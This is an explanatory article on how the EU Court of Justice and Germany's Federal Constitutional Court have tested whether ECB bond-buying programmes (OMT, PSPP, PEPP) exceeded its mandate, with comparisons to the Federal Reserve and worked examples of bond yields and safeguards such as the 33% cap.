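# How courts test whether central banks exceed their mandates: the ECB bond-buying cases, the Federal Reserve, and AI rulers

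## What is a central bank's mandate, and who can say it was exceeded?

A central bank is a public institution that issues a currency and influences the cost of borrowing, mostly by setting short-term interest rates and by buying or selling financial assets. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the countries that use the euro, together with their national central banks, and the Federal Reserve does it for the United States. Unelected officials run both institutions. Their authority comes from legal texts that set out the bank's objectives and powers, which together form its mandate. The bank may not act outside that mandate, even for good reasons.

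Since 2012, politicians, academics and thousands of other citizens in Germany have asked judges to rule that the ECB exceeded its mandate when it bought, or offered to buy, government bonds. Lawyers call an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", when the body that took it had no authority to do so. A central bank that lends to a government where the law forbids such loans acts ultra vires, even if the loan ends a crisis. If it misreads the economy and lets inflation climb, it has only done badly a job it was authorized to do. Mandate-scope review is an outside check on whether a body stayed within its mandate, and it leaves others to judge how well the body performed.

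### Why independence makes the limits matter

Governments that control the money supply are tempted to ease credit before an election, because this pleases voters at once and the inflation it causes arrives later. *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme* (2015), a legal case note on the first EU ruling about ECB bond purchases, gives this as the usual argument for central bank independence, since a bank that takes no orders from the government can hold its policy steady through the electoral cycle. The ECB's web page *Independence* also links independence to stable prices and refers to theoretical and empirical research in support.

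The EU gives its central bank a great deal of independence. The *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, forbids the ECB and its decision-makers to seek or take instructions from EU institutions, governments or anyone else. The leaders of the member states appoint the six members of the Executive Board for a single eight-year term. Only the EU's highest court can remove a member early, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to. Those six and the governors of the euro states' central banks form the Governing Council, which decides monetary policy and meets in confidence. The ECB must report annually to the European Parliament and other institutions, but none of them can overrule its decisions. The EU's Court of Auditors may examine only the operational efficiency of the bank's management. Unless the treaties are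 rewritten, judges are therefore the only outsiders who can stop the bank.

According to the case note, democracies accept such an arrangement because people have traditionally regarded monetary policy as a technical task with a correct solution, which experts can find better than politicians can. Economic policy, by contrast, involves value judgments and so belongs to elected bodies. This justification weakens as the bank appears to move beyond the technical task. The note leaves room for doubt about whether the two kinds of decision can be separated in practice. That doubt is serious, because interest rates always favour some people (borrowers, say) over others (savers), and it strengthens the case for legal limits. If central bankers make choices with winners and losers, expertise alone cannot justify leaving those choices to them. The justification must then rest on the consent that elected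 governments and parliaments gave when they wrote and ratified the mandate, which covers only the powers set out in the text.

This matters more in the euro area for two reasons. First, a national central bank works alongside an elected government that shares its political system and public, but the ECB has no such counterpart. Second, the euro's founders designed a currency union in which each state is responsible for its own debts. If the ECB took on one state's debt at the risk of the others, it would change that arrangement without a vote in any parliament.

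### What the law gives the ECB, and what it withholds

Article 127, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), ranks the ECB's aims. The ECB's primary objective is price stability. Its secondary objective, which it must pursue "without prejudice" to the first, is to support the general economic policies in the Union so as to contribute to the EU's wider aims, which include full employment and protection of the environment. "Without prejudice" means that the bank may pursue the secondary objective only so far as price stability allows, and "support" implies that somebody else makes the policies.

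The same article lists the basic tasks, the first of which is to define and implement monetary policy. The Statute allows the ECB to carry out its tasks by, among other things, buying and selling securities outright in the financial markets.

Article 123 sets the best-known limit. The text on EUR-Lex bars the ECB and the national central banks from giving overdrafts or any other credit to governments and other public bodies, and from buying debt instruments "directly from them". Lawyers and economists call this monetary financing, in which a central bank pays a government's bills with money it creates. Much of the litigation has been about the word "directly", because it leaves open what the ECB may do when the seller is a private investor.

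Two general rules underlie these specific ones, both in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's other founding treaty. The principle of conferral limits the EU to the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties, and the states keep all others. The principle of proportionality bars EU action that goes beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. To assess proportionality, courts usually ask separately whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a milder one would achieve that aim, and whether the measure's disadvantages are excessive relative to the aim.

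Conferral matters especially for the ECB because the treaties separate monetary policy from economic policy. For the states that use the euro, monetary policy belongs exclusively to the EU. Taxation, public spending and most other economic policy remain with national governments, which coordinate with one another at EU level. If the ECB makes economic policy, it therefore exceeds its own mandate and also takes a power that the member states kept.

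Congress set the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary statute. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 created the system, and a 1977 amendment requires it to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking them. Congress can change the Act by passing another law, and after the 2008 financial crisis it narrowed the Fed's power to make emergency loans. The EU's legislature can amend some articles of the ECB's Statute, including the one on buying and selling securities, but every member state must agree to change the articles on the bank's objectives, its independence and the ban on direct purchases. A court's reading of the ECB's mandate is therefore much harder to reverse than an American court's reading of the Fed's, and legislators have less chance to settle a dispute themselves.

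### How buying a bond lowers a state's borrowing cost

A government bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. The government sells new bonds to investors, mainly banks, on the primary market and receives the proceeds. Investors then trade the bonds on the secondary market, where the government receives nothing. A central bank might buy bonds there from a pension fund with newly created money, and it is not obvious at first why this would help the government.

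Take a bond that pays €4 a year for ten years and also repays €100 at the end. An investor who buys it for €100 earns 4% a year, which is the bond's yield. More exactly, the yield is the rate *y* at which the future payments, discounted to today, add up to the price:

price = 4/(1 + *y*) + 4/(1 + *y*)² + … + 104/(1 + *y*)¹⁰

The bond's payments are fixed, so its yield falls when its price rises. If a central bank buys on a large scale and the price rises to about €108.53, anyone who buys at that price earns only 3%.

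The state still owes €4 a year on the old bond, so it gains only when it next borrows. Investors who can earn only 3% on an existing ten-year bond will accept roughly 3% on a new one, so the state can raise €100 by promising €3 a year instead of €4. On €10 billion of new debt, that saves €100 million a year. Because states constantly replace maturing bonds with new ones, the saving applies to more of their debt over the years.

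The expectation of purchases can have some of this effect even if the central bank buys nothing. An investor who believes that the central bank stands ready to buy will worry less about being unable to sell the bond, and will pay more for it at the outset. The standard example is the ECB's September 2012 plan for Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it would buy bonds of euro states in an assistance programme. The ECB had still not used the plan when *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme* appeared three years later, yet the note credits the announcement with an important part in ending the acute phase of the euro crisis.

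Lower yields on government bonds also serve the monetary purpose. They pull down other interest rates, because investors who sold bonds to the central bank look for something else to buy and banks have more cash to lend. Firms and households then borrow and spend more, and inflation rises. The ECB gave such reasons for its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), the large-scale buying of government bonds that it began in 2015, when it feared that inflation would stay too low. *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its judgment, describes how the programme served an inflation target of just under 2% and let states borrow on considerably better terms than they could otherwise have obtained.

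A central bank cannot make credit cheaper in general without also making it cheaper for governments, which are among the largest borrowers in any economy. Even an ordinary cut in interest rates has this effect. If a fiscal effect were enough to prove that a bank exceeded its mandate, nearly all monetary policy would be unlawful. But courts cannot rely on a stated monetary purpose alone, because a bank could then fund any government it liked and claim to be pursuing price stability. Judges have had to find a test between these two positions.

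### Two courts and a procedure that joins them

The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the EU's highest court and gives binding interpretations of EU law. The Statute expressly allows it to review the ECB's acts and omissions, and the ECB's independence does not exempt it from that review. In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the ruling on OMT, the Luxembourg judges recorded the German court's summary of their earlier case law, which was that the bank's independence covers the powers the treaties gave it but does not let it decide how far those powers reach.

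Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, reviews the acts of public authorities against the country's constitution, the Basic Law. It does not try the ECB, so challengers have sued the German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for failing to resist the ECB. They have also objected to the role of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, in the purchases. Whether the German authorities had a duty to act depends on whether the ECB exceeded its powers, so a question of EU law comes before German judges.

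They can pass that question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg by a preliminary reference, the procedure by which a national court asks, during a case, what EU law means or whether an act of an EU institution is valid. According to the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, most national courts may choose whether to refer, but a court of last instance must. The Court of Justice has held since 1987 that only it may declare an EU act invalid. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* lists checking the legality of EU acts among the procedure's main purposes, along with helping national judges and keeping EU law uniform across the member states.

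The OMT case followed the usual steps. Several groups, one with more than 11,000 signatories, and the parliamentary group of the Left Party brought complaints to the German court in Karlsruhe. In January 2014 that court suspended the proceedings and sent written questions to the EU court in Luxembourg, which it had never done before. Eleven governments, the European Parliament, the European Commission and the ECB itself submitted observations. The EU court held a hearing in October 2014, and an advocate general, who advises the judges independently, delivered an opinion in January 2015. The court gave its judgment that June, about seventeen months after receiving the questions. The EU court rules only on the questions of EU law and takes the facts as the national court presents them. The case then returns to the national court, which must decide it in line with the answer.

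That, at least, is how the Court of Justice of the European Union described the procedure when Italy objected that the German judges did not regard themselves as bound. The German Constitutional Court still reserves a final check for itself. In its 2020 press release, it argues that the EU has only the powers conferred by its member states, which remain the "Masters of the Treaties". If no national court could ever review an EU act, EU institutions could enlarge their own powers by interpretation and in effect amend the treaties alone. The German court also concedes that if any state could readily have its own courts decide which EU acts are valid, EU law would no longer apply uniformly. It therefore says that it will defer to the Court of Justice even on readings it finds doubtful, provided that they follow recognised methods and are not arbitrary. No higher court can settle a disagreement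 between the two over whether a reading meets that condition.

### The programmes and the rulings

The sums grew as the litigation went on. By November 2019 purchases under the PSPP had reached about €2,088 billion, according to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP), a more flexible scheme launched in March 2020, stood at €750 billion when RP Online's *Verstoß gegen das Grundgesetz* reported on the German judgment that May, and the ECB later enlarged it. Bentzien's *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB* (12 November 2026) put the remaining holdings at €1,259 billion for PEPP and €2,031 billion for the wider asset purchase programme, which includes the PSPP. His article covers the latest decision in the series, which the Federal Constitutional Court summarises in *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme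 (PEPP)* (2026). An earlier round ended when the German judges refused to order further enforcement of their 2020 judgment, as Der Spiegel reported in *Bundesverfassungsgericht lehnt Klagen gegen EZB-Anleihenkauf ab*.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2012 | ECB | Adopts the main features of OMT |
| 14 January 2014 | German Constitutional Court | Refers questions on OMT to Luxembourg |
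| 4 March 2015 | ECB | Adopts the decision that launches the PSPP |
| 16 June 2015 | Court of Justice of the European Union | Finds OMT lawful, subject to safeguards (*Gauweiler*) |
| 21 June 2016 | German Constitutional Court | Accepts that ruling, with conditions, and rejects the OMT challenges |
| 18 July 2017 | German Constitutional Court | Refers questions on the PSPP |
| 11 December 2018 | EU Court of Justice | Finds the PSPP lawful (*Weiss*) |
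| March 2020 | ECB | Launches the PEPP |
| 5 May 2020 | Federal Constitutional Court | Declares the PSPP decisions and part of the *Weiss* ruling ultra vires |
| 29 April 2021 | German Constitutional Court | Rejects applications to enforce the 2020 judgment |
| November 2026 | Federal Constitutional Court | Dismisses two challenges to the PEPP as inadmissible |

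## How do judges separate monetary from economic policy?

The ECB may make monetary policy but not economic policy, and the treaties do not define monetary policy. *Opinion of Advocate General Cruz Villalón* (Cruz Villalón, 2015), which advised the EU court on OMT, points out that in economic terms monetary policy is part of general economic policy. Because the division is purely legal, judges have had to use legal tools to draw the line.

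The EU court uses the objectives-and-instruments test, in which judges consider mainly a measure's aim and then the means it uses. They compare these with the aims of monetary policy named in the treaties, chiefly price stability, and the tools listed in the ECB's Statute. The court developed the test in three rulings, the first of which did not concern an act of the ECB.

### Pringle and the rescue fund

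During the debt crisis, the euro states agreed to set up the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a permanent fund that helps euro states in financial trouble on strict conditions. In March 2011 the member states' leaders decided to add a paragraph to the treaty confirming that the euro states could create such a fund. They used a simplified amendment procedure, which cannot change the part of the treaty that reserves monetary policy to the EU. Thomas Pringle challenged the decision in the Irish courts, and Ireland's Supreme Court sent questions to the EU Court of Justice. If the fund belonged to monetary policy, the leaders had used the wrong procedure to return an exclusive EU power to the states.

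In *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union classed the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund for euro-area states, as economic policy. The fund's aim was to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole, which the judges considered clearly distinct from price stability. A stable euro area may well help to keep the currency stable, but the judges held that an economic measure does not become a monetary one merely because it may have indirect effects on the euro. They also found that the fund's means, financial assistance to states, clearly fell outside monetary policy. Finally, they noted that the fund complemented the EU's recently tightened rules on national budgets. Those rules were meant to prevent debt crises, and the fund would manage the crises that happened anyway.

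The ruling came on 27 November 2012, less than three months after the ECB announced OMT. In the dispute that followed, opponents of OMT could cite it to argue that a measure to stabilise the euro area by helping troubled states is economic policy, and the ECB could cite it to argue that indirect effects do not change whether a measure is monetary or economic policy.

### What the ECB announced in September 2012

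By 2010, as Cruz Villalón recounts, the financial crisis that began in 2008 had become a debt crisis for several euro states. In the summer of 2012, investors who feared that the euro would break up demanded ever higher interest from some of those governments. The fear could be self-fulfilling, since higher interest made the debts harder to service and a break-up more likely. On 26 July Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes", within its mandate, to preserve the euro. Six weeks later the Governing Council approved the main features of OMT.

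In a press release that the Court of Justice of the European Union reproduced in its judgment, the ECB announced that it would buy government bonds on the secondary market, mainly those with one to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance on the amount. A state could qualify only if it had an assistance programme from the ESM or its predecessor and fully respected the economic conditions attached. The ECB would absorb from the financial system as much money as its purchases put in. It would stop buying once it had achieved its objectives, or if the state broke the conditions. The Governing Council kept full discretion over whether to buy, even when a state met every condition.

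The ECB had still bought nothing under the programme nine years after announcing it, according to *Consistency and Coherence in Adjudicating the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük, 2021). The judges in Luxembourg therefore had to classify the programme from a press release and some draft legal texts, with no purchases to examine.

The ECB said that it wanted to safeguard the transmission of its monetary policy and preserve a single policy across the euro area. Transmission is the process by which a central bank's decisions affect prices, through the rates that commercial banks charge firms and households. Government bonds matter to this process because other borrowers in a country tend to pay more when their government does, and because banks hold these bonds and use them to obtain cash. The ECB argued that fear of a break-up had pushed some states' yields above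 the level that their economies justified, so that a cut in its own interest rate no longer reached firms in those countries. It therefore presented lower borrowing costs for governments as a step towards making monetary policy work again.

The EU court agreed that this was a monetary aim. If the ECB's decisions have no effect in part of the euro area, its policy is no longer single and it is less able to keep prices stable. The instruments were easy to classify as monetary, because the Statute expressly allows the ECB to buy and sell securities. OMT might also help to stabilise the euro area, an aim that *Pringle* had placed in economic policy. The court applied *Pringle* in reverse and held that a monetary measure does not become an economic one merely because it may have indirect effects on the euro area's stability.

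### The German court's objections to OMT

The German court had also started from *Pringle* when it referred the case in 2014, according to EU Law Radar, a website on EU case law. It read *Pringle* to mean that the rescue fund was economic policy because the fund directly pursued an economic objective. In the court's view, the ECB may support the EU's general economic policies but may not pursue one of its own, and several features of OMT showed that it was pursuing one. The German government disagreed, defending OMT as lawful in principle and arguing that the ECB would exceed its mandate only with a measure that was obviously economic policy.

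The ECB normally acts for the euro area as a whole, but under OMT it would buy only certain states' bonds, which made the programme look like economic policy. Cruz Villalón did not find this objection convincing, because the disruption lay in those states' bonds and buying others would not have fixed it. The EU court agreed, and added that nothing in the treaty obliges the ECB to use measures that apply to every euro state. This answers the objection but does not show that the aim was monetary, because a plan to rescue particular governments would be just as selective.

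The link to the rescue fund's conditions was harder for the ECB to defend. If the bank buys a state's bonds only while that state carries out an agreed programme of economic reforms, it seems to be helping to enforce the programme. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's reference, the Bundesbank thought that the condition contradicted the ECB's stated aim of repairing monetary policy transmission, because the ECB would leave transmission broken in any state that failed to carry out the reforms. The Bundesbank also denied that anyone can divide a state's bond yield into a justified part and an irrational part. One group of complainants argued similarly that yields in 2012 were genuine market prices and that the ECB had manipulated them.

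The ECB replied that it needed the condition to prevent moral hazard, because a government that could suddenly borrow cheaply might put off reforms. The EU court accepted this. It reasoned that the ECB must respect the principle of sound public finances and support the general economic policies in the Union, so it may make sure that its purchases do not undermine the reform programmes. The judges also noted that a state could not obtain purchases merely by complying with its programme, because the ECB would buy only if it also found a disruption to the transmission of monetary policy or to the single monetary policy.

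This explains why a bank with a monetary aim might attach an economic condition, but it does not fully answer the Bundesbank's objection. When transmission has broken down in a state that is breaching its programme, the economic condition overrides the monetary aim, and the judgment does not explain why such a measure is still primarily about transmission. The best available explanation is that public bodies often have to pursue their aims within limits that exist for other reasons. The ECB must not weaken governments' incentive to manage their budgets soundly, so it may have to leave some disruptions to transmission uncorrected.

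Advocate General Cruz Villalón went further than the EU court on this point. The Left Party's parliamentary group had argued that the ECB did not simply rely on conditions set by others, because it helped negotiate and monitor the assistance programmes. He largely agreed. A buyer can protect itself against moral hazard by insisting on conditions set by a third party, he wrote, but the ECB was too involved for these conditions to count as a third party's. Its purchases could become another means of enforcing the reforms. He therefore proposed to class OMT as monetary policy only if the ECB, once it activated OMT, withdrew from all direct involvement in the assistance programme of the state concerned. The EU court did not adopt this condition and found it enough that the ECB had decided "in a wholly independent manner" to tie its purchases to the programmes. Judges could have checked the advocate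 general's condition without relying on what the ECB says about its aims.

The German court's remaining worry was that OMT could let states circumvent the ESM, which can also buy bonds on the secondary market but under stricter requirements. Cruz Villalón thought that an independent monetary programme naturally has requirements of its own. The EU court answered that the ECB was not acting in the ESM's place. It conceded that a bond purchase tied to a reform programme may be economic policy when the ESM makes it, but held that the same purchase need not be economic policy when the ECB makes it, because the two bodies have different objectives.

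In 2016 the German Federal Constitutional Court let OMT stand, ruling that it did not violate the complainants' rights if the ECB kept to the conditions the EU court had placed on the programme (*Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme*, 2016).

### Weiss and the effects that everyone could foresee

The PSPP had few of the features that had made OMT suspicious. The ECB and the national central banks bought the bonds of nearly all euro states, roughly in proportion to each country's share of the ECB's capital, and attached no reform conditions. The ECB also had a different reason for buying. By March 2015 its main interest rates were close to zero and one was negative, which left little room to raise inflation by cutting rates, so it bought bonds to get banks to lend more.

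The German court's second reference, in 2017, therefore focused on effects. Purchases on this scale were bound to make borrowing cheaper for governments and change commercial banks' balance sheets. According to Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük, the German judges argued that the ECB must have intended, or at least knowingly accepted, any effect it could foresee with certainty, and that such an effect therefore could not count as indirect.

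The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018). The court explained in its press release on the ruling that the ECB can influence inflation only through measures that affect the real economy, and that a government might seek the same effects for its own purposes. If the ECB had to refrain from acting whenever it foresaw and knowingly accepted such effects, it could not use the means the treaties give it.

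Even an ordinary interest rate cut has economic effects that the ECB's economists can predict. If predicting an effect made it an unlawful aim, the ECB's powers would shrink as its forecasts improved. *Weiss* therefore establishes that foreseeable economic effects do not by themselves make a measure economic policy, but it leaves open which effects, if any, would. The German court also did not think that every economic effect made a measure unlawful. It wanted the ECB to weigh such effects against its monetary aim.

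### What makes an effect indirect?

In *Gauweiler* and *Weiss*, the EU court excused only indirect economic effects, so a direct one might still take a measure outside the mandate. The court has never said how to tell direct effects from indirect ones. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük show that the everyday meaning of the words produces odd results. A bank that sells a bond to the ECB immediately holds cash instead, which is a direct effect on its balance sheet, yet the court treated it as indirect. Price stability is the one effect that certainly belongs to monetary policy, but it is plainly indirect because it comes about only after several steps. The court might have meant that every effect is indirect except those on price stability and the singleness of monetary policy. But then the distinction would not separate monetary from economic policy, because many economic measures also affect prices.

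Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük propose a different reading, under which an economic effect is harmless if it is a necessary part of the transmission of monetary policy. They argue that the PSPP passes this test. The purchases were supposed to raise inflation by giving banks cash and cheaper funding so that they could lend more, and the savings for governments are a side effect. OMT fails, in their view, because its direct effect was to end a liquidity crisis, in which governments that could pay their debts in the long run were struggling to borrow on bearable terms. Transmission recovered only as a consequence. ESM assistance has a comparable effect, and the court had classed that assistance as economic policy in *Pringle*. They conclude that the court decided the PSPP and OMT cases inconsistently.

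The ECB's own defence of OMT lends them some support. As Cruz Villalón described that defence, the programme aimed directly to reduce the interest rates that investors demanded from certain states, and this would then restore the bank's monetary instruments. Even so, the conclusion seems too firm. The EU court recorded as undisputed that a government's yields play a decisive role in the rates that other borrowers in the country pay. If so, lower government yields were a necessary part of transmission under OMT as well. The difference is that OMT was meant to repair transmission, whereas the PSPP relied on transmission that still worked, at least in part. Neither the treaty nor the case law settles whether such repairs count as monetary policy when they also rescue a government.

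### Can the ECB classify its own act by naming its aim?

The test depends mainly on objectives, so the same bond purchase can count as monetary or economic policy depending on its stated aim. Suppose the ECB buys €10 billion of one state's three-year bonds from investors. The yield on these bonds falls from 7% to 5%, and local banks cut their rate on loans to firms from 8% to 6%. The state then issues €10 billion of new bonds and pays €200 million a year less in interest than it would have before the purchases.

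| Step in the test | ECB says it wants its rate cuts to reach local firms | ECB says it wants to keep the state solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Price stability, through transmission | Financial stability of a state and of the euro area |
| Instrument | Secondary-market purchase, which the Statute allows | The same purchase |
| Cheaper loans for firms | The result that the ECB seeks | A by-product |
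| €200 million saved by the state | An indirect effect, which does not change the class | The result that the ECB seeks |
| Class | Monetary policy, within the mandate | Economic policy, outside the mandate |

The main criticism of the test is that the same trade, with the same consequences, is lawful if classed as monetary policy and ultra vires if classed as economic policy. In its 2020 judgment on the PSPP, the German court complained that the EU court "accepts the proclaimed objectives of the ECB as fact without further scrutiny" (quoted in Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük). That would let the ECB set the limits of its own powers, contrary to the principle of conferral.

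Defenders of the test can reply that a stated aim is only a starting point. For Cruz Villalón, using a monetary instrument creates a presumption that the measure is monetary policy, which evidence of a different objective can rebut. He accepted the ECB's account of its aims because nobody seriously disputed the market turmoil of 2012. The complainants cited an August 2012 ECB bulletin linking the coming measures to the irreversibility of the euro, but he thought this too little to prove a hidden purpose. He then checked whether the programme's features contradicted the stated aim, which led him to his condition on the ECB's double role.

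In the invented case, such a check could show that the ECB's stated aim is false. Suppose the ECB says it is repairing transmission, but each quarter it buys as many bonds as the state needs to sell, and it keeps buying after loan rates for firms have returned to normal. A court would then have good reason to reject the ECB's explanation, because the purchases follow the state's budget. If the ECB instead buys only while loan rates are out of line, its purchases fit its explanation.

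Judges cannot tell a programme's aim from its design when the design would suit both a monetary and an economic aim, and this was nearly true of OMT. A bank that wanted to restore the transmission of monetary policy and a bank that wanted to save certain governments from default would both have promised to buy those governments' bonds without a fixed limit, and both would have had reason to insist on reforms. In *Gauweiler* the Court of Justice of the European Union took the objective from the ECB's press release and examined the programme's features mostly to see whether they ruled that objective out. Critics therefore go too far if they mean that the ECB can make any purchase lawful by describing it well, but they are right that in doubtful cases the ECB's own description has decided the matter.

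Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük also defend the EU court by arguing that the German judges overlooked the word "indirect", and that direct economic effects could still make a measure economic policy, whatever aim the ECB announced. But the court has not yet found a direct economic effect in an ECB programme, and in all three rulings it chose the classification that allowed the measure to stand.

Conduct over time is better evidence of purpose than an announcement. Judges had little conduct to examine with OMT, although the ECB's decision not to buy bonds once markets had calmed fits its stated aim. By the time of *Weiss*, the ECB and the national central banks had been buying bonds under the PSPP for more than three years, so judges could have compared the programme's stated aim with its effects. *Similar, Therefore Different*, a case note on the ruling, criticises the court for declining to examine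 the programme's actual effects.

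## Which safeguards make government bond purchases lawful?

A purchase programme that counts as monetary policy can still break the ban on monetary financing in Article 123. If judges applied the ban only to purchases made directly from governments, a central bank could evade it by buying the bonds from a commercial bank that had held them only briefly. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) in its PSPP judgment, the ban is also absolute, so the ECB cannot defend purchases that circumvent it by showing that it needed them to keep prices stable. The ECB therefore has to build limits into a programme, which the courts call safeguards.

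### When buying from investors amounts to buying from the state

In *Gauweiler*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ECB may not buy government bonds from investors if the purchase would in practice have the same effect as buying them directly from the state. The judges based this equivalence test on the purpose of the ban on buying directly from states. According to the preparatory papers for the Maastricht Treaty, which laid the legal basis for the euro, the drafters wanted to encourage states to run sound budgets and feared that central bank money would lead them into excessive debt.

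Buying bonds from investors rather than directly from the state fails as a safeguard if investors know for certain that the ECB will soon buy the bonds they are bidding for. Suppose investors would normally demand 5% to lend to a state for five years, but they know that in a week the ECB will pay a price that corresponds to a yield of 3%. They will accept little more than 3% from the state and sell the bonds to the ECB at a small profit. They take almost no risk, and the ECB has in effect set the price and financed the state. If investors cannot be sure of the resale, they must consider what the bonds would be worth if they had to keep them, so the price again depends on the state's finances.

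A programme is also unlawful if it weakens a state's incentive to manage its budget soundly. A government that plans a deficit must expect to borrow from investors who can refuse to lend or charge higher interest.

The test allows purchases that make borrowing cheaper. The EU court accepted that buying bonds on the secondary market influences prices on the primary market, and it called this effect inherent in transactions that the treaty allows. Whether the purchases are lawful depends on how far investors and governments can rely on them. Most of the later dispute has been about whether the purchases were certain or only very likely.

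### The OMT safeguards and the German court's six conditions

OMT was a hard case for the ECB because the programme had no fixed limit. The bank told the EU court that it would wait a minimum period after a bond was issued before buying it, and would not announce in advance that it had decided to buy or how much. The judges concluded that investors therefore could not be certain the ECB would buy their bonds.

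The EU court relied on OMT's narrow reach when it considered budget incentives. The ECB would buy only as much as it needed to repair transmission, and only short-dated bonds of states in reform programmes that could borrow on the markets again. It could sell the bonds at any time and cut back its purchases if a government issued more short-dated debt to take advantage of them. The link to reform programmes had counted against the ECB when the judges asked whether OMT was monetary policy, but it helped the bank on budget incentives, because a government under strict supervision has less opportunity to overspend.

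The German court had also worried about losses. The ECB had agreed to the same treatment as private creditors, so if a state could not pay and the other creditors agreed to a debt cut, the ECB would lose money too. The EU court replied that central banks cannot operate in markets without risking losses, and that the treaty does not require the ECB to have priority over other creditors.

On 21 June 2016 the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted this result, despite serious objections to the reasoning. It allowed the Bundesbank to take part in OMT only on six conditions:

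- The ECB does not announce purchases in advance.
- It limits the volume from the outset.
- It sets a minimum period between issue and purchase beforehand, long enough to keep the terms of issue undistorted.
- It buys only the bonds of states that can fund themselves on the bond market.
- It holds bonds until they mature only in exceptional cases.
- It reduces or stops purchases, and sells what it has bought, once the intervention is no longer necessary.

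The German judges presented these conditions as a restatement of *Gauweiler*, but two of the conditions go further than that judgment. The EU court had said that the ECB could adopt OMT without setting a quantitative limit before the programme began, but the German Federal Constitutional Court read the judgment as requiring the ECB to fix the volume beforehand and keep it secret. The EU court had also said that the option of holding bonds to maturity was not decisive. Because that court had relied on the possibility that the ECB would sell the bonds, the German court inferred that the ECB must normally hold them only temporarily.

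If the ECB carried out OMT without meeting the conditions, it would act ultra vires, and the German government and the Bundestag would have to take steps against it. Both also had a duty to monitor the programme. Because the ECB never used OMT, nobody had to apply the conditions.

Critics thought the EU court had made the ban too weak. In *Dismantling the Boundaries of the ECB's Monetary Policy Mandate*, Feld, Fuest and colleagues argued that the ban exists so that each government faces an interest rate that reflects its own conduct, and that the conditions of an assistance programme cannot replace this pressure. Before the German court ruled, they advised it to accept the outcome of *Gauweiler* but set stricter standards of its own, and it did something close to that.

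By one estimate, the announcement of OMT alone lowered the yields on two-year Spanish and Italian bonds by two percentage points. This is a problem for the EU court's approach, because a waiting period and secrecy about individual purchases could not limit a fall that happened without any purchases. The best reply is that market pressure improves a government's budget only when the interest rate depends on that government's policies. If part of the rate in 2012 reflected fear that the euro would break up, as the ECB claimed, no single government could have removed that part by cutting its deficit.

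### How the PSPP met the test

The ECB could keep quiet about the size of OMT because it held the programme in reserve. With the PSPP, it wanted investors to know that large purchases would continue until inflation rose, so it announced monthly amounts for the wider asset purchase programme. Sciarra's *Legal Limits on the ECB's Actions* recounts that the ECB bought €60 billion a month from March 2015, €80 billion from April 2016 and €60 billion again from April 2017. It then cut this to €30 billion and later €15 billion a month during 2018. From January to October 2019 it only reinvested the proceeds of maturing bonds, and in November 2019 it resumed net purchases at €20 billion a month.

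Announcements like these seem to breach the first of the German court's conditions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union still approved the programme in *Weiss*. Its press release, *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), explains that although investors could expect the ECB to buy many government bonds overall, an investor bidding for a particular bond could not be certain that the ECB would buy it in the foreseeable future.

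Several rules helped preserve this uncertainty. The ECB and the national central banks of the euro states, which together form the Eurosystem, could not buy a new bond, or existing bonds that matured at about the same time, during a blackout period after the new bond's issue. The ECB did not publish the length of this period and told the EU court only that it lasted days rather than weeks. The judges considered this sufficient because the period was a minimum and the purchase might come months or years later. The ECB also published its holdings only as totals. It gave priority to private assets, so the amount left for government bonds could vary from month to month.

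The Eurosystem could hold at most 33% of any one bond issue and 33% of a state's outstanding bonds. These limits made investors less certain that the Eurosystem would buy their bonds, and meant that every state still had to find private lenders for most of its debt.

The capital key, each national central bank's share in the ECB's capital, determined how much of each country's debt the Eurosystem bought. If the key allots €10 billion of purchases to a state that issues €40 billion of bonds in a year, the Eurosystem buys the equivalent of 25% of the new debt. If the government doubles its borrowing to €80 billion, the allotment stays at €10 billion and covers 12.5%, so the government must sell the extra €40 billion to investors who can see its finances getting worse. If the ECB had bought in proportion to debt, it would have bought more bonds of governments that borrowed more.

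The PSPP also required a state's bonds to have a rating of at least Credit Quality Step 3 on the Eurosystem's scale, according to the ECB's decision as set out by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Weiss*. The ECB could make an exception only for a state in an assistance programme, and it had to suspend purchases of that state's bonds during each review of the programme. If a state lost its rating, the Governing Council would decide whether to sell the bonds already bought.

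In the Federal Constitutional Court's view, limits on loss sharing protected the Bundestag's control over the German budget. National central banks made 90% of the purchases and the ECB 10%, and each national central bank bought the bonds of its own country. The national central banks did not share losses on the government bonds they bought, so a default by Italy, for example, would not have forced the Bundesbank to cover losses at the Bank of Italy. With more than €2 trillion of bonds at stake, the court said, a scheme for sharing those risks would have violated the Basic Law, at least if the ECB could change the scheme's terms afterwards.

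### The 33% cap in a €10 billion bond issue

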